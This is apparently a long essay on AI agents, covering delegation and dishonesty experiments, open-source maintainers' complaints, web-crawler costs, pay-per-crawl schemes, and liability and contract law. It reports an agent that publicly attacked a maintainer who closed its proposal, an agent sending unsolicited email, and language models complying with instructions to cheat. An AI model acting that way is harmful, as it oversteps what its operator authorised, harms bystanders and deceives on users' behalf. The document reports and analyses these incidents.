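The figure of 15 per cent is close to the roughly 14 per cent that turning the dial at random would produce, since only one of its seven positions counted as honest. Some participants may also have picked a middle position without thinking of it as cheating. However, Köbis and colleagues got similar results when they changed the labels to mention only profit, and their main findings held when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest. The drop from 95 to 75 per cent among those who wrote rules doesn't depend on the dial, and the researchers had not expected it.

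The third study came closer to how people instruct agents today by having 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

Another 975 people acted as the human agents and were paid to follow their instructions. About half of those told to cheat fully refused and reported honestly, whereas the language models overwhelmingly complied. The most effective remedy was adding to the user's message a strongly worded ban on cheating at this particular task, but somebody would have to write such a ban for every task. The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently. The results of the first two studies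 do not depend on any language model.

These findings support Shneiderman more than Maes. The interface that required the least from users, the kind Maes thought overloaded people would need, produced the most dishonesty. Understanding the agent better would not necessarily help, because some of the participants who turned the dial to "maximize profit" presumably knew that this would lead to dishonesty. Making users state what they want done might help more.

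Other experiments have had mixed results. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022) had people delegate a logic task either to another participant or to an algorithm that performed equally well, and found signs that delegating to the algorithm helped them evade punishment when things went badly. But *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) found that people could become more cooperative by delegating in a game where group members pay into a common fund and all risk losing their remaining money if the fund falls short. The same paper cites a study in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with a person. Whether delegation makes people behave worse probably depends on who loses by it and on how precisely they have to commit themselves in advance.

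### People who never chose the agent

Participants in the die-rolling study took a few cents from researchers who had agreed to pay. An agent used outside a study can harm people who have not consented and who can neither see its instructions nor stop it.

Volunteers who maintain open-source software were among the first to complain about agents. Anyone may propose a change to such a project, and a maintainer has to review it. Agents have made proposals easy to write, but reviewing them still takes almost as much work as before. If an agent writes a proposal every five minutes and each takes half an hour to check, a maintainer would need 144 hours to review one day of its work.

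Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, estimated in mid-2025 that about a fifth of the security reports his project received were AI "slop" and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. In January 2026, he ended the project's payments for security reports. Many of the slop reports came from people who had used AI to write them, not from agents working alone, but they took up just as much of the project's time.

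The following month, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project required a human to understand each contribution and had reserved this task for newcomers. The agent then looked into Shambaugh's past work and published a blog post that named him, accused him of prejudice and speculated that he was insecure. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh did not know who ran the agent and had to appeal publicly for that person to come forward. The operator eventually did so anonymously, called the agent a social experiment, and denied having told it to write the attack. Outsiders cannot easily check that denial. If it is true, the operator, the only person who could have interrupted the agent, was not watching it.

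Unwanted e-mail can anger people even when it is friendly. On Christmas Day 2025, agents in AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit organisation Sage, were trying to perform random acts of kindness. One of them sent a thank-you e-mail to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go, who responded furiously. Sage then told its agents not to send unsolicited e-mails.

Many communities have written their own rules. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024. The terminal program Ghostty began in 2025 by requiring contributors to disclose their use of AI. LLVM, a large project that builds compiler tools, adopted a policy in January 2026 that lets people use AI but requires them to read and understand the result before asking for a review. The policy bans agents from acting in the project's spaces without a human's approval, and keeps the easiest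 tasks for people who are learning.

Disclosing that an agent is involved and providing a human contact would arguably resolve most of these complaints. Koster asked robot authors for much the same in 1993. A maintainer who knows that an agent wrote a proposal can apply the project's rule without spending half an hour on the code, and a maintainer who can reach the agent's user can ask them for a correction.

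However, disclosure did not prevent either of the last two incidents. MJ Rathbun's website identified it as an AI agent, which is how Shambaugh knew to close the proposal. The e-mail to Pike named the model that had written it. Shambaugh had no human he could contact, so the reply is stronger in his case. Pike could have found out who ran AI Village, but he objected to receiving the message at all.

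A reachable human also has to respond quickly. If an agent sends an e-mail every two minutes and its user takes twelve hours to answer a complaint, another 360 people will receive one in the meantime. Deleting an attack from a blog does not remove copies of it or change the minds of people who have read it. It therefore seems reasonable to require a human's approval, as LLVM does for contributions, before an agent publishes something about a named person or writes to strangers. Under the notification rule, this would mean setting the threshold for acting alone so high for these actions that the agent can never reach it.

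None of these measures restrains a user who hides the agent's involvement. GitHub, the site that hosts much open-source software, responded in February 2026 by letting projects accept proposals only from existing collaborators or accept none. These restrictions keep out undisclosed agents, but also the human newcomers for whom matplotlib had reserved its task.

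## When an agent's use of resources becomes a harm, and who should pay

Open-source maintainers complain that agents waste their time, and website owners complain about the computing resources agents use. Judges have had to decide whether every unwanted use of a machine is a wrong, or only a use that makes it work worse. Suppose John's agent loads five pages from a camera shop's website that has told agents to stay away. The shop loses perhaps a tenth of a cent, and no other customer notices. A landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage, but a computer is movable property, or a "chattel", and the owner of a chattel usually has to show some harm. The main question in two Californian cases is how much harm the owner must show.

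### eBay and the 100,000 requests

In *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.* (2000), Judge Ronald Whyte of the federal district court for northern California considered a robot that did very little damage. Bidder's Edge let people search over a hundred auction sites at once, and about 69 per cent of its listings came from eBay. eBay had allowed it to crawl the site for 90 days while they negotiated a licence, but they could not agree on how it should search. eBay wanted Bidder's Edge to search the site only when one of its own users submitted a query. Bidder's Edge wanted to keep copying the listings into its own database, which made searches faster and let it alert people to new items.

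The Bidder's Edge robot sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. eBay put this at up to 1.53 per cent of the requests it received, and Bidder's Edge at no more than 1.11 per cent. eBay could not point to any interruption in service or lost customers. It claimed between $45,323 and $61,804 for ten months, or roughly 0.15 to 0.2 cents a request. Whyte thought the calculation was flawed, partly because eBay had charged Bidder's Edge a proportional share of the cost of its whole system instead of the extra cost the robot had caused.

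eBay compared the robot to an army of 100,000 robots a day entering a competitor's store to check prices. Whyte replied that these robots would have to be fewer than two in every hundred customers, and nobody else in the store could see them or be held up by them. What persuaded him was the prospect of imitation. If Bidder's Edge could do this, other companies would too, until eBay's system slowed down, failed or lost data. He wrote that eBay did not have "to wait for such a disaster" before going to court. He banned the automated queries until trial and ordered eBay to post a $2 million bond in case the ban turned out to be wrong.

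Whyte also wrote, much more broadly, that even a small use deprived eBay of that part of its capacity, and that "[t]he law recognizes no such right to use another's personal property." On that view, John's five pages are a legal wrong.

### Intel and the six e-mails

The Supreme Court of California rejected the broader statement in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six e-mails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 employees over 21 months. He took people off his list when they asked. When Intel tried to block him, he sent the messages from other computers, and he sent another round after Intel demanded in writing that he stop.

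Intel lost by four votes to three, according to Internet Library. The majority held that an electronic message is a trespass to chattels only if it damages the computer that receives it or impairs its functioning, or threatens to. Using a little of Intel's processors and storage for a moment was not enough without "some measurable loss". Intel argued that it had lost its employees' time, but the majority replied that employees are not chattels. Intel also could not count the hours its technicians spent blocking the messages, because a company could then turn anything into an injury by spending money to prevent it. This part of the decision excludes much of what hosts have complained about since Koster's day, including administrators' lost time.

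The majority read Whyte's decision as resting on the likelihood of imitation, and did not say that he had reached the wrong result. Nobody seemed likely to imitate Hamidi. The majority read two other robot cases the same way. Register.com, which registers internet domain names, could not measure the load from a rival's robot, but it won after one of its officers predicted that every internet company would copy the rival. Ticketmaster lost because the robot's use was very small and the judge saw no sign of "dozens or more parasites joining the fray".

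The law protects land more strictly than chattels partly because an owner may use reasonable force to protect a chattel even from harmless interference. A website's nearest equivalent to force is a technical block, but blocks often fail. eBay blocked 169 internet addresses, and Bidder's Edge switched to others. The weakness of blocks seems the best argument for Intel, which lost *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi*. One of the dissents stressed that Intel had expressly told Hamidi it did not want his e-mails. A court could treat harmless use as lawful until the host clearly refuses it and the visitor evades the refusal. The majority did not adopt that rule, even though Hamidi had evaded Intel's blocks.

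People who do serious harm can also escape liability under their rule. In a later Californian case, summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson, the defendants were accused of copying private legal and medical files without permission. The claim for trespass to chattels failed because the files and the computer still worked as before, so the victims needed a law that protects information.

Amazon would face the same difficulty if it tried this claim against Perplexity, since Comet probably puts no more load on its servers than a human customer does. Like eBay, Amazon would have to argue from the load that many more such agents would create.

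### Many small uses

Techdirt's *Bidder's Edge Barred from Surfing eBay* almost immediately raised the obvious objection to Whyte's reasoning, that anyone who visits eBay's site slows it down for everyone else.

A standard formula from queueing theory shows why the number of robots matters so much. If a server can handle $\mu$ requests a second and $\lambda$ arrive at random moments, the average response time is

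$$T = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

If a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and receives 900 from ordinary customers, its response time $T$ is 10 milliseconds. Each robot adds 1.5 per cent to the customers' load, or 13.5 requests a second. The first robot raises the response time to 11.6 milliseconds, which nobody will notice. With six robots it is 53 milliseconds, with seven it is 182, and with eight the queue grows without limit.

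The seventh robot does about 80 times as much harm as the first, although the two behave identically. Removing any of the seven would help equally, so it would be odd to blame only the last to arrive. This supports Whyte's refusal to consider Bidder's Edge alone. But if the same server received only 500 customer requests a second, seven robots would raise the response time from 2 milliseconds to about 2.5, which would do the host little harm. The argument therefore depends on evidence that imitators are likely and that the host has little spare capacity. Whyte had some evidence of imitation, because Bidder's Edge resumed crawling after learning that its competitors were listing eBay's auctions.

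The answer to Techdirt is Koster's old point that a host pays for capacity to serve customers, not robots. That point is weaker against a shopping agent like John's. A similar distinction appeared in a 1997 e-mail exchange involving a founder of Bidder's Edge, between customers who use a tool to check a site and a single company that checks it repeatedly and sells what it finds.

### What the traffic counts measure

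Whether the imitators have now arrived depends on which bots are counted. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear announced in Cloudflare's 2026 report, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, that "agent traffic" had crossed a historic threshold because more than half of internet traffic was non-human. They treated every bot as an agent, including the crawlers that build search indexes.

The measurement also covers only requests for HTML, the text and structure of a web page. Bots made 57.4 per cent of these requests on Cloudflare's network in early June 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Someone who watches a two-hour film may request one HTML page and several gigabytes of video, while a crawler that reads 100 pages makes 100 HTML requests. Counting all data would probably give people a much larger share. Cloudflare's network carries over a fifth of the web, and the share of bots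 may differ elsewhere. An agent that passes for an ordinary browser may also be counted as a person.

Most of the bots Cloudflare can identify do not act on behalf of a particular person. In June 2026, 52 per cent of crawler requests were for training AI models, and over 36 per cent came from crawlers that mix training with search or agent use. Crawling for search alone was a small and shrinking share. PPC Land reports earlier Cloudflare figures that cover only AI bots. In September 2025, training accounted for nearly 80 per cent of these bots' activity, search for 18 per cent and requests prompted by a user for 2 per cent.

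Two other companies found similarly small shares for agents that work for a user. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* summarises a report by the security firm Human Security, whose customers' AI-driven traffic nearly tripled in 2025. Crawlers collecting training data made up 68 per cent of that traffic, and scrapers collecting data for immediate use made up 32 per cent. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser reached 1.7 per cent in December, after growing nearly 80-fold in a year. Of their activity, 77 per cent was on product and search pages.

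Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports that DataDome counted nearly 25 billion "AI agent" requests in the third quarter of 2026, half of them from two of Meta's crawlers. Requests from browsers operated by agents rose from 12.5 million in August to 58.2 million in September, although traffic from one such browser, Comet, fell by 65 per cent between July and September. If September had a third of the quarter's total, these browsers made about 0.7 per cent of that month's "AI agent" requests.

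Cloudflare, Human Security and DataDome all sell tools for controlling bots, so they gain if website owners find the numbers alarming. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has different interests because it pays for its own servers and sells bulk access to its content. It reported in April 2025 that bots made about 35 per cent of its page views but at least 65 per cent of its most expensive traffic. A bot's page view was therefore about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

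The reason is caching. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular articles in data centres near its readers, so it can send them out cheaply. People mostly want the same few articles, but crawlers also read obscure ones, which have to come from the central servers. Cloudflare and the Swiss university ETH Zurich found the same pattern more widely, according to PPC Land. Over 90 per cent of the pages that large crawlers process have unique content, so a stored copy of one page can't be used to serve the next.

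These figures suggest crawlers are already a real cost to some hosts and shopping agents mostly are not, although an agent that compares a thousand shops for one customer behaves more like a crawler than a shopper.

### A thousand restaurants

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, described such an agent to investors on 5 November 2026, as *Вместо посетителей — счёт за серверы* (Antipov, 2026) reports. In his example, someone asks an AI to choose a restaurant for dinner. A person would look at two or three websites, but the agent reads 1,000, downloads the menus and compares the prices. The diner goes to one restaurant, so the other 999 have served the agent's requests without gaining a customer.

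Prince's example gave no costs, so suppose the agent opens five pages on each site and each page, including pictures, is 2 megabytes. At 9 cents a gigabyte, sending these 10 megabytes costs the restaurant 0.09 cents. If preparing each page costs another 0.01 cents, the visit costs 0.14 cents, and the 1,000 restaurants together spend $1.40 serving the search for one dinner. A person who opened five pages on each of three sites would cost those restaurants 0.42 cents in total, so the agent's search costs about 330 times as much to serve.

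No single restaurant would notice 0.14 cents. If 10,000 diners a day send agents like this, each restaurant pays $14 a day, or about $420 a month. But if the diners spread themselves evenly, each restaurant gets ten of them a day at $1.40 each, which is probably less than it would pay to attract them by advertising. A restaurant that agents never choose still pays $420 a month and gets no customers from them.

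These are average costs, and it would be easy to repeat eBay's mistake in calculating its damages. Many restaurants pay a fixed monthly fee for their website, so an extra visit costs them nothing until traffic exceeds what the fee covers. An agent that skips the pictures would also use far less data.

Antipov notes that shops and travel companies want agents that bring them customers, while news sites and others that depend on advertising may only lose from them. If an agent reads an article and summarises it for John, he never sees the advertisements beside it. The newspaper's main loss is then the reader, not the bandwidth. Trespass to chattels would not cover that loss, because the server still works perfectly.

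The example also shows waste that a fair distribution of diners would not remove. Suppose all the restaurants are equally good and their prices for a meal range evenly from $30 to $60. The lowest of $n$ prices is then on average $30 + 30/(n+1)$ dollars, so looking at the $n$th restaurant saves the diner an average of

$$\frac{30}{n} - \frac{30}{n+1} = \frac{30}{n(n+1)} \text{ dollars.}$$

Checking a second restaurant saves the user $5, but checking the thousandth saves only 0.003 cents and costs that restaurant's owner 0.14 cents. An agent that had to pay 0.14 cents per restaurant would stop after 145, and its user would pay about 18 cents more for dinner than after a search of all 1,000. Real restaurants differ in more than price, so a longer search may be worth more than this, but an agent that pays nothing has no reason to stop.

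There is a good argument for charging the provider first, because it decides how many pages its agent opens and can pass the cost on to its users. John asked for dinner and doesn't know whether his agent read 20 menus or 1,000. The restaurant can't tell either, because it sees only its own five pages.

### Limits, puzzles and shared copies

The easiest remedy for a host is a rate limit. A server that receives too many requests from one address can return status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and specify how long to wait. This delays the visitor and anyone else who shares the address. A rate limit would have slowed Bidder's Edge until it changed addresses, but it would not slow Prince's agent, which requests only five pages from each restaurant.

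Some hosts make visitors do a calculation before they can enter. Anubis, a free program that Xe Iaso released in 2025, works this way. The server sends a random text $c$, and the visitor's browser has to find a number $x$ for which the hash of $c$ and $x$ together begins with a set number of zeros. There is no shortcut, so the browser tries one number after another. Each character of the hash has 16 possible values, so finding a hash that begins with $d$ zeros takes an average of $16^d$ attempts, or 65,536 for four zeros. The server can check the answer by computing one hash.

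Suppose an old phone manages 100,000 attempts a second and one processor in a data centre manages five million. The phone's owner waits about two-thirds of a second for each puzzle. Prince's agent could solve the puzzles for all 1,000 restaurants in 13 seconds, for well under a tenth of a cent. Adding a fifth zero would make the phone's owner wait over ten seconds and still cost the agent very little. These puzzles have kept out many crawlers, largely because simple crawlers do not run the code on a page. An agent that operates a real browser solves them automatically. Solving the puzzles also uses the visitor's electricity and earns the host nothing.

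Shared copies reduce the work instead of moving it to someone else. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy reports Cloudflare's estimate that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots re-fetches unchanged pages. Crawlers have long been able to check with a server whether a page is newer than their copy, but the server still has to respond to each check. Cloudflare can see when many pages change and is testing whether it can notify search companies, so that their crawlers don't have to check. Conroy says the project is limited to search and does not share content.

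OpenAI already pays Cloudflare for such hints, according to Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*. The websites benefit from having fewer requests to serve. In the restaurant example, if all 10,000 diners use the same provider and it keeps one copy of each menu, a restaurant that changes its five pages once a day serves five pages instead of 50,000.

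But this copy is very similar to the database that eBay did not want Bidder's Edge to build. eBay preferred a fresh search for each user's question, to reduce the load and give more accurate results. If each question led to one request, searching on demand would have put less load on eBay than Bidder's Edge's crawling up to 100,000 questions a day, and more beyond that. Accuracy is harder to judge, because an auction price can change within seconds while a menu may stay the same for months. A copy is also useless for pages that differ for each user, such as John's basket.

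### Charging for requests

A web server begins every reply with a status code. The code 404, for example, means the server could not find the page. The web's designers reserved 402, "Payment Required", in the 1990s, but it went largely unused because there was no agreed way to pay.

Cloudflare revived the HTTP response code 402, "Payment Required", on 1 July 2025, in *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025). The owner of a website decides whether to admit each crawler free, charge it or block it. If a crawler that is charged includes an offer to pay in its request, the server sends the page with the usual code 200. Otherwise the server replies with 402 and a price, and the crawler can try again with an offer. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the owner. PPC Land notes that the scheme works only for websites that route their traffic through Cloudflare.

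Two scholars argued about such a market when Intel's case was before the court. Richard Epstein, writing for several industry groups, wanted the law to treat any unauthorised use of a server as a trespass. He predicted that owners would admit most visitors anyway and that "simple one-on-one negotiations" would take care of the rest. Mark Lemley, writing for a group of law professors, replied that this rule would require hundreds of millions of users to get permission in advance. An automatic price weakens Lemley's objection, because an agent can accept or refuse it in a fraction of a second. It also makes Epstein's strict rule less necessary, because a host can withhold the page until someone pays instead of suing.

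Lohe's *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* opened a waiting list in July 2026 for a broader version that covers any page, data set or online tool. Agents pay through an open protocol called x402, using stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of an ordinary one. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up* explains that Cloudflare checks the payment before it forwards the request, so an agent that does not pay uses none of the host's own capacity.

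Conroy acknowledges that charging by the request may not reflect how much an AI company uses a page. A crawler may fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare therefore introduced *Pay Per Use* (2026), which entered its test phase on 30 September. AI companies report when they have used a publisher's work, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. The search company Ceramic.ai, for example, has a scheme that pays publishers when their content appears in its search results.

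A charge per request can cover the cost of serving an agent, whether or not the agent finds anything useful. A charge per use rewards the work that went into an article, but it would pay little or nothing to a restaurant whose menu the agent read and rejected. Charging per use also relies on buyers to report their own use, which a publisher can't easily check.

Prince has suggested that a site might charge an agent less if the agent explains its visit. A travel company could admit an agent for free if the agent is planning a family holiday, since the visit might lead to a booking. This would separate likely customers from mere readers, but an agent can easily lie about its purpose. An honest explanation can also hurt the user. If John's agent tells a shop that he needs a camera by Friday, the shop has less reason to offer him a good price.

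### How many sites charge, and whom tolls favour

Take-up is still limited. Cloudflare's system for charging crawlers was still in private beta in December 2025, when the company added a way for crawlers to look up which sites charge. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* that the broader version entered a closed beta at the end of September 2026. Cloudflare's *Monetization Gateway beta* (2026) names Ceramic.ai and the investor network Stocktwits among its users and invites applications from sellers in the United States. Private contracts are more common, and Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023.

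Critics could object that tolls favour large firms, and there is some evidence for this among sellers. EMARKETER's *Cloudflare marketplace lets websites charge AI bots for scraping* lists Condé Nast, TIME, the Associated Press and Fortune among the first to try the scheme. An AI company may need the Associated Press, but it can replace one small food blog with another.

Large buyers have an advantage too. If a page costs $p$ and a provider uses one copy to answer $m$ users, it pays $p/m$ per user. At 1 cent a page, a student whose new agent has one user would pay $50 to read five pages on each of 1,000 sites. A provider with 10,000 users asking about the same restaurants that day would pay half a cent per user, if the sites allow it to reuse the copies.

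Google may not have to pay at all. Weiss and colleagues complain that it uses the same crawler for search and for AI, so a website cannot easily refuse one without the other. They estimate that Google supplies about 88 per cent of the visitors that websites get through referrals, so a website that blocked the crawler could lose most of those visitors. A toll that Google can avoid and its competitors cannot would strengthen Google's position. Cloudflare competes with Google in some markets, but that does not make the problem less real.

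Cloudflare's position deserves the same suspicion. The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026) reports that from 15 September Cloudflare would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare can set the default for a fifth of the web and also sells the system through which crawler operators pay for access, so it has a strong interest in both the default and paid access.

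Still, small buyers might be worse off without tolls, because a host that cannot charge an unknown agent may refuse it. A posted price at least lets anyone buy a single page. You.com, another AI search company, is testing a version in which agents pay for one premium article at a time.

The effect on small sites depends on how easily an agent can do without them. Prince's agent has 1,000 menus to choose from, so it loses almost nothing by skipping a restaurant that charges a cent to show its prices. Most restaurants would probably end up charging nothing and paying the 0.14 cents themselves, as they already pay for the printed menu in the window.

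## Who answers for what an agent does

A restaurant can absorb a cost of 0.14 cents, but not the loss of its booking system. If an agent wipes that system, the owner needs to find someone who is liable for the damage and can afford to pay. Bystanders need this even more, because they usually gain nothing from the agent and have no contract with anyone behind it.

In *Liability for Autonomous Agent Design* (1999), Carey Heckman of Stanford Law School and Jacob Wobbrock, whose thesis imagined the stolen ski boat, examined what American law offered such people. They describe a consultant who looks after clients' network servers. Before each job, the consultant's mobile agents travel to the client's server, gather information about it and return with a report. When an agent damages a server, the client sues the consultant, who blames the agent's developers. Here the client is the host, the consultant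 is the user and the developers are the provider.

### Three claims over a damaged server

The client could sue for negligence. It would have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the damage, and that the law holds that person responsible for damage of this kind. One common test of reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $p$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss, leaving it out is careless when

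$$B < pL.$$

Suppose the agent wipes one server in every 2,000 it visits, and each loss costs $50,000. The expected loss is $25 a visit. If the agent could prevent the loss by making a $5 backup on each visit, a designer who left out the backup was probably careless. If the backup cost $40, leaving it out might be reasonable.

The consultant could be careless too, for example by running a test version on a live server. The client may not know whose mistake caused the harm, because it cannot see how the agent works. Heckman and Wobbrock explain that when harm results from successive acts by different people, those people, not the client, have to prove who was responsible.

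A designer is liable only for kinds of injury that a reasonable person could foresee, though the extent of the injury need not be foreseeable. Lost files are a foreseeable result of an agent that deletes files. Heckman and Wobbrock's example of an unforeseeable result is an avalanche in the Swiss Alps, started when an agent makes a sleeping laptop beep loudly.

The client's own conduct also affects how much it can recover. Suppose it ignored a warning not to run the agent on its type of server, and a court puts 90 per cent of the fault on the client. In some states it would still recover $5,000 of its $50,000 loss, but it would recover nothing in states that bar claims by whoever was mostly at fault.

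Under strict product liability, the client would have to prove only that a defective and unreasonably dangerous product had caused the harm, not that anyone had been careless. The reasoning is that a producer can absorb or insure against such losses more easily than a customer can. But this claim would probably fail, because the doctrine covered only products, and the consultant used the agents to provide a service. Most states also excluded purely financial losses, such as a day's missed sales. In 1999 no court had treated software as a product for this purpose. American courts have since moved in that direction. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI proceed in a case about a teenager's suicide.

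The third claim, misrepresentation, applies when someone falsely claims expertise and a customer relies on it. Heckman and Wobbrock give the example of Stockbroker Stanley, an on-screen agent with an honest face and a fine suit, whose terrible advice costs thousands of people their money. The consultant's agent could cause similar harm if it introduced itself as a certified engineer and reported that the backups were in order, and the client therefore made none of its own. The client would have a claim against whoever made the agent present itself that way.

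A Canadian tribunal decided a case of this kind in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, but the airline's policy did not allow this. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

### How design shifts the blame

Heckman and Wobbrock expected greater autonomy to shift blame from users to designers, because a user who does not control an agent is less responsible for what it does. They did not think anyone could avoid responsibility by blaming the agent itself, and noted that courts had rejected such defences. Since January 2026, a California statute has likewise barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that another person was at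 fault, so the statute does not settle the dispute between the consultant and the developers.

The more an agent learns from its user, the less its designer can foresee what it will do. Heckman and Wobbrock thought this might be enough to excuse the designer from liability for negligence. That would give companies an incentive to make their agents less predictable. A court could reply that the designer can at least foresee that such an agent will change unpredictably, and should limit the changes. Heckman and Wobbrock recommend slowing an agent's adaptation so that people can supervise it.

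They also wanted agents to decide only questions with clear standards, such as whether a speed exceeds 120 kilometres an hour, and not whether a fabric looks attractive. Language models can now answer many questions of the second kind, so this rule would forbid much of what people want from an agent. But those decisions are still the hardest to judge afterwards. A court can easily establish whether John's agent spent more than $400, but not whether it chose carelessly between two cameras.

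Designers are more likely to face claims for misrepresentation if an agent acts like a human, and openness protects them. Heckman and Wobbrock predicted that courts would tend to hold the designer responsible if users could not understand what an agent would do. Companies therefore have a legal reason to provide the explanations Norman wanted. They also have a reason to ask John to approve every step, because his approval helps them blame him later. But if he has clicked "approve" 200 times in an afternoon, the last click is poor evidence that he understood the risk.

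### Contracts that no person reads

John's agent may order a camera from a shop's computer without anyone on either side reading the order. Lawyers once doubted whether such an exchange could form a contract, because a contract requires intention and a program has none.

American states settled the point with the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts version, in the Legislature's *Section 14*, lets two electronic agents form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also form a contract with a program, for example by clicking a button they know will complete a purchase. The Act's drafters held that the intention a contract requires comes from the way people program and use the machine. They considered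 an electronic agent a tool, but expected that programs might one day learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to adapt the definition.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, wrote a similar rule for international trade. Article 12 of its *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2007), which the UN adopted in 2005, bars courts from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed each step. The Convention excludes purchases for personal or household use, so it would not apply to John's camera. Article 12 also does not specify whose contract it is.

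The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), adopted in 2024, sets rules for attributing the actions of automated systems. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an action. If they have not, it is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose. To identify that person, a court can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected result does not change the attribution. Other laws determine what the person owes. The Model Law has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

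### The wrong camera

Suppose John tells his agent to buy a Canon EOS A2 for at most $400. The agent confuses two listings and pays $390 for a different model, from a shop that does not take returns.

Under the American Act, John has probably bought the camera. The Act lets a person undo their own mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The person must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. But John's agent made this mistake, so he would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which seldom helps a buyer whose order looked normal to the seller. A customer in the European Union could usually return goods bought online within 14 days without giving a reason, whoever made the mistake.

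The UN Model Law covers surprises like this in its optional Article 8. The shop could not rely on the order if John could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that he did not expect it. John might meet the first condition but not the second, because people order that model every day. If the agent had ordered 100 of the cameras for $39,000 and had them sent to a small flat, the shop should have suspected an error, and John could probably cancel.

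The second condition is harder to apply when the seller is also a program. In 2017, a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine caused its system to buy ether from the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. B2C2's program accepted the trades automatically, and Quoine reversed them the next day. In 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal held that Quoine had no right to reverse them. Most of the judges considered what B2C2's programmer had known while writing and running the program, and found that the programmer had not known the other side would be trading by mistake. Article 8 might lead to a different result, because it also covers what B2C2 should have known.

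The European Law Institute, an association that drafts model rules, adopted rules on "digital assistants" in April 2025 that give consumers more protection (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). According to *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II*, Article 22 limits how far a consumer is bound when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. John might then be able to reject the $390 camera even though the shop could not have known of the error. Sophia Tang of Wuhan University questioned whether this was fair to traders. Her concern seems justified, because the shop neither chose the agent nor caused its mistake. It would be fairer for the shop to keep the sale and for John to recover his loss from the provider.

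Companies that trade through agents can settle this in advance. A working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the Institute has not adopted, offers three definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose a wholesaler's contract lets a shop's agent order up to 50 cameras at a time, the shop has set its agent's limit at 10, and the agent orders 40:

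- Under the first definition, an outcome is unexpected if it falls outside the limits in the contract. The order for 40 is not.
- Under the second, the test is what the parties could reasonably expect. The answer depends on the facts, including how many cameras the shop usually orders.
- Under the third, an outcome is unexpected if it departs from the limits the user set. The order is unexpected, because the shop had set a limit of 10.

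The third definition suits the shop best, but the wholesaler cannot see the shop's settings. Unless the contract also requires the shop to disclose them, the wholesaler has to fill the order without knowing whether the shop can later reject it.

### The user, the provider and the others

A restaurant harmed by an agent might first look for the agent's owner, as it would if a dog had bitten a customer. But an agent can have several kinds of owner, according to Yip and Cunningham's *Some Issues on Agent Ownership*. The programmer or the programmer's employer owns the copyright in the code. A customer buys or hires a copy, and whoever runs the copy owns the active agent for as long as it runs, although the law at the time did not recognise ownership of a running program. One copy can also become a hundred agents, each learning different things. If an agent is built on a language model, the company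 that owns the model is another candidate.

An agent could also name a false owner. Under the technical standard that Yip and Cunningham examined, an agent could register a "NoBody" as its owner, or a person could enter someone else's name, without anyone checking. Signed web requests can now identify the agent's provider, but generally not its user.

If John sends a friend to buy the camera, the law of agency applies. John is bound by what he authorised, or by what he led the shop to think he had authorised. If the friend goes beyond that, John may not have to pay, and the shop can pursue the friend. Balke and Eymann (2008), in *The Conclusion of Contracts by Software Agents*, concluded that existing law did not allow the same rules to apply to software, because only a legal person can be an agent in this sense. John would also have no claim against a program that exceeded its instructions.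 Most lawyers therefore treat software as a tool and consider the user bound by whatever it does. Balke and Eymann acknowledge that this encourages users to supervise their agents, but call it very harsh.

However, the company behind the software can be a legal agent. In 2024, a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue Workday, whose software screens applications, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent under discrimination law. Under this theory, an employer cannot avoid discrimination law by handing the decision to a software company, and the software company may also be liable.

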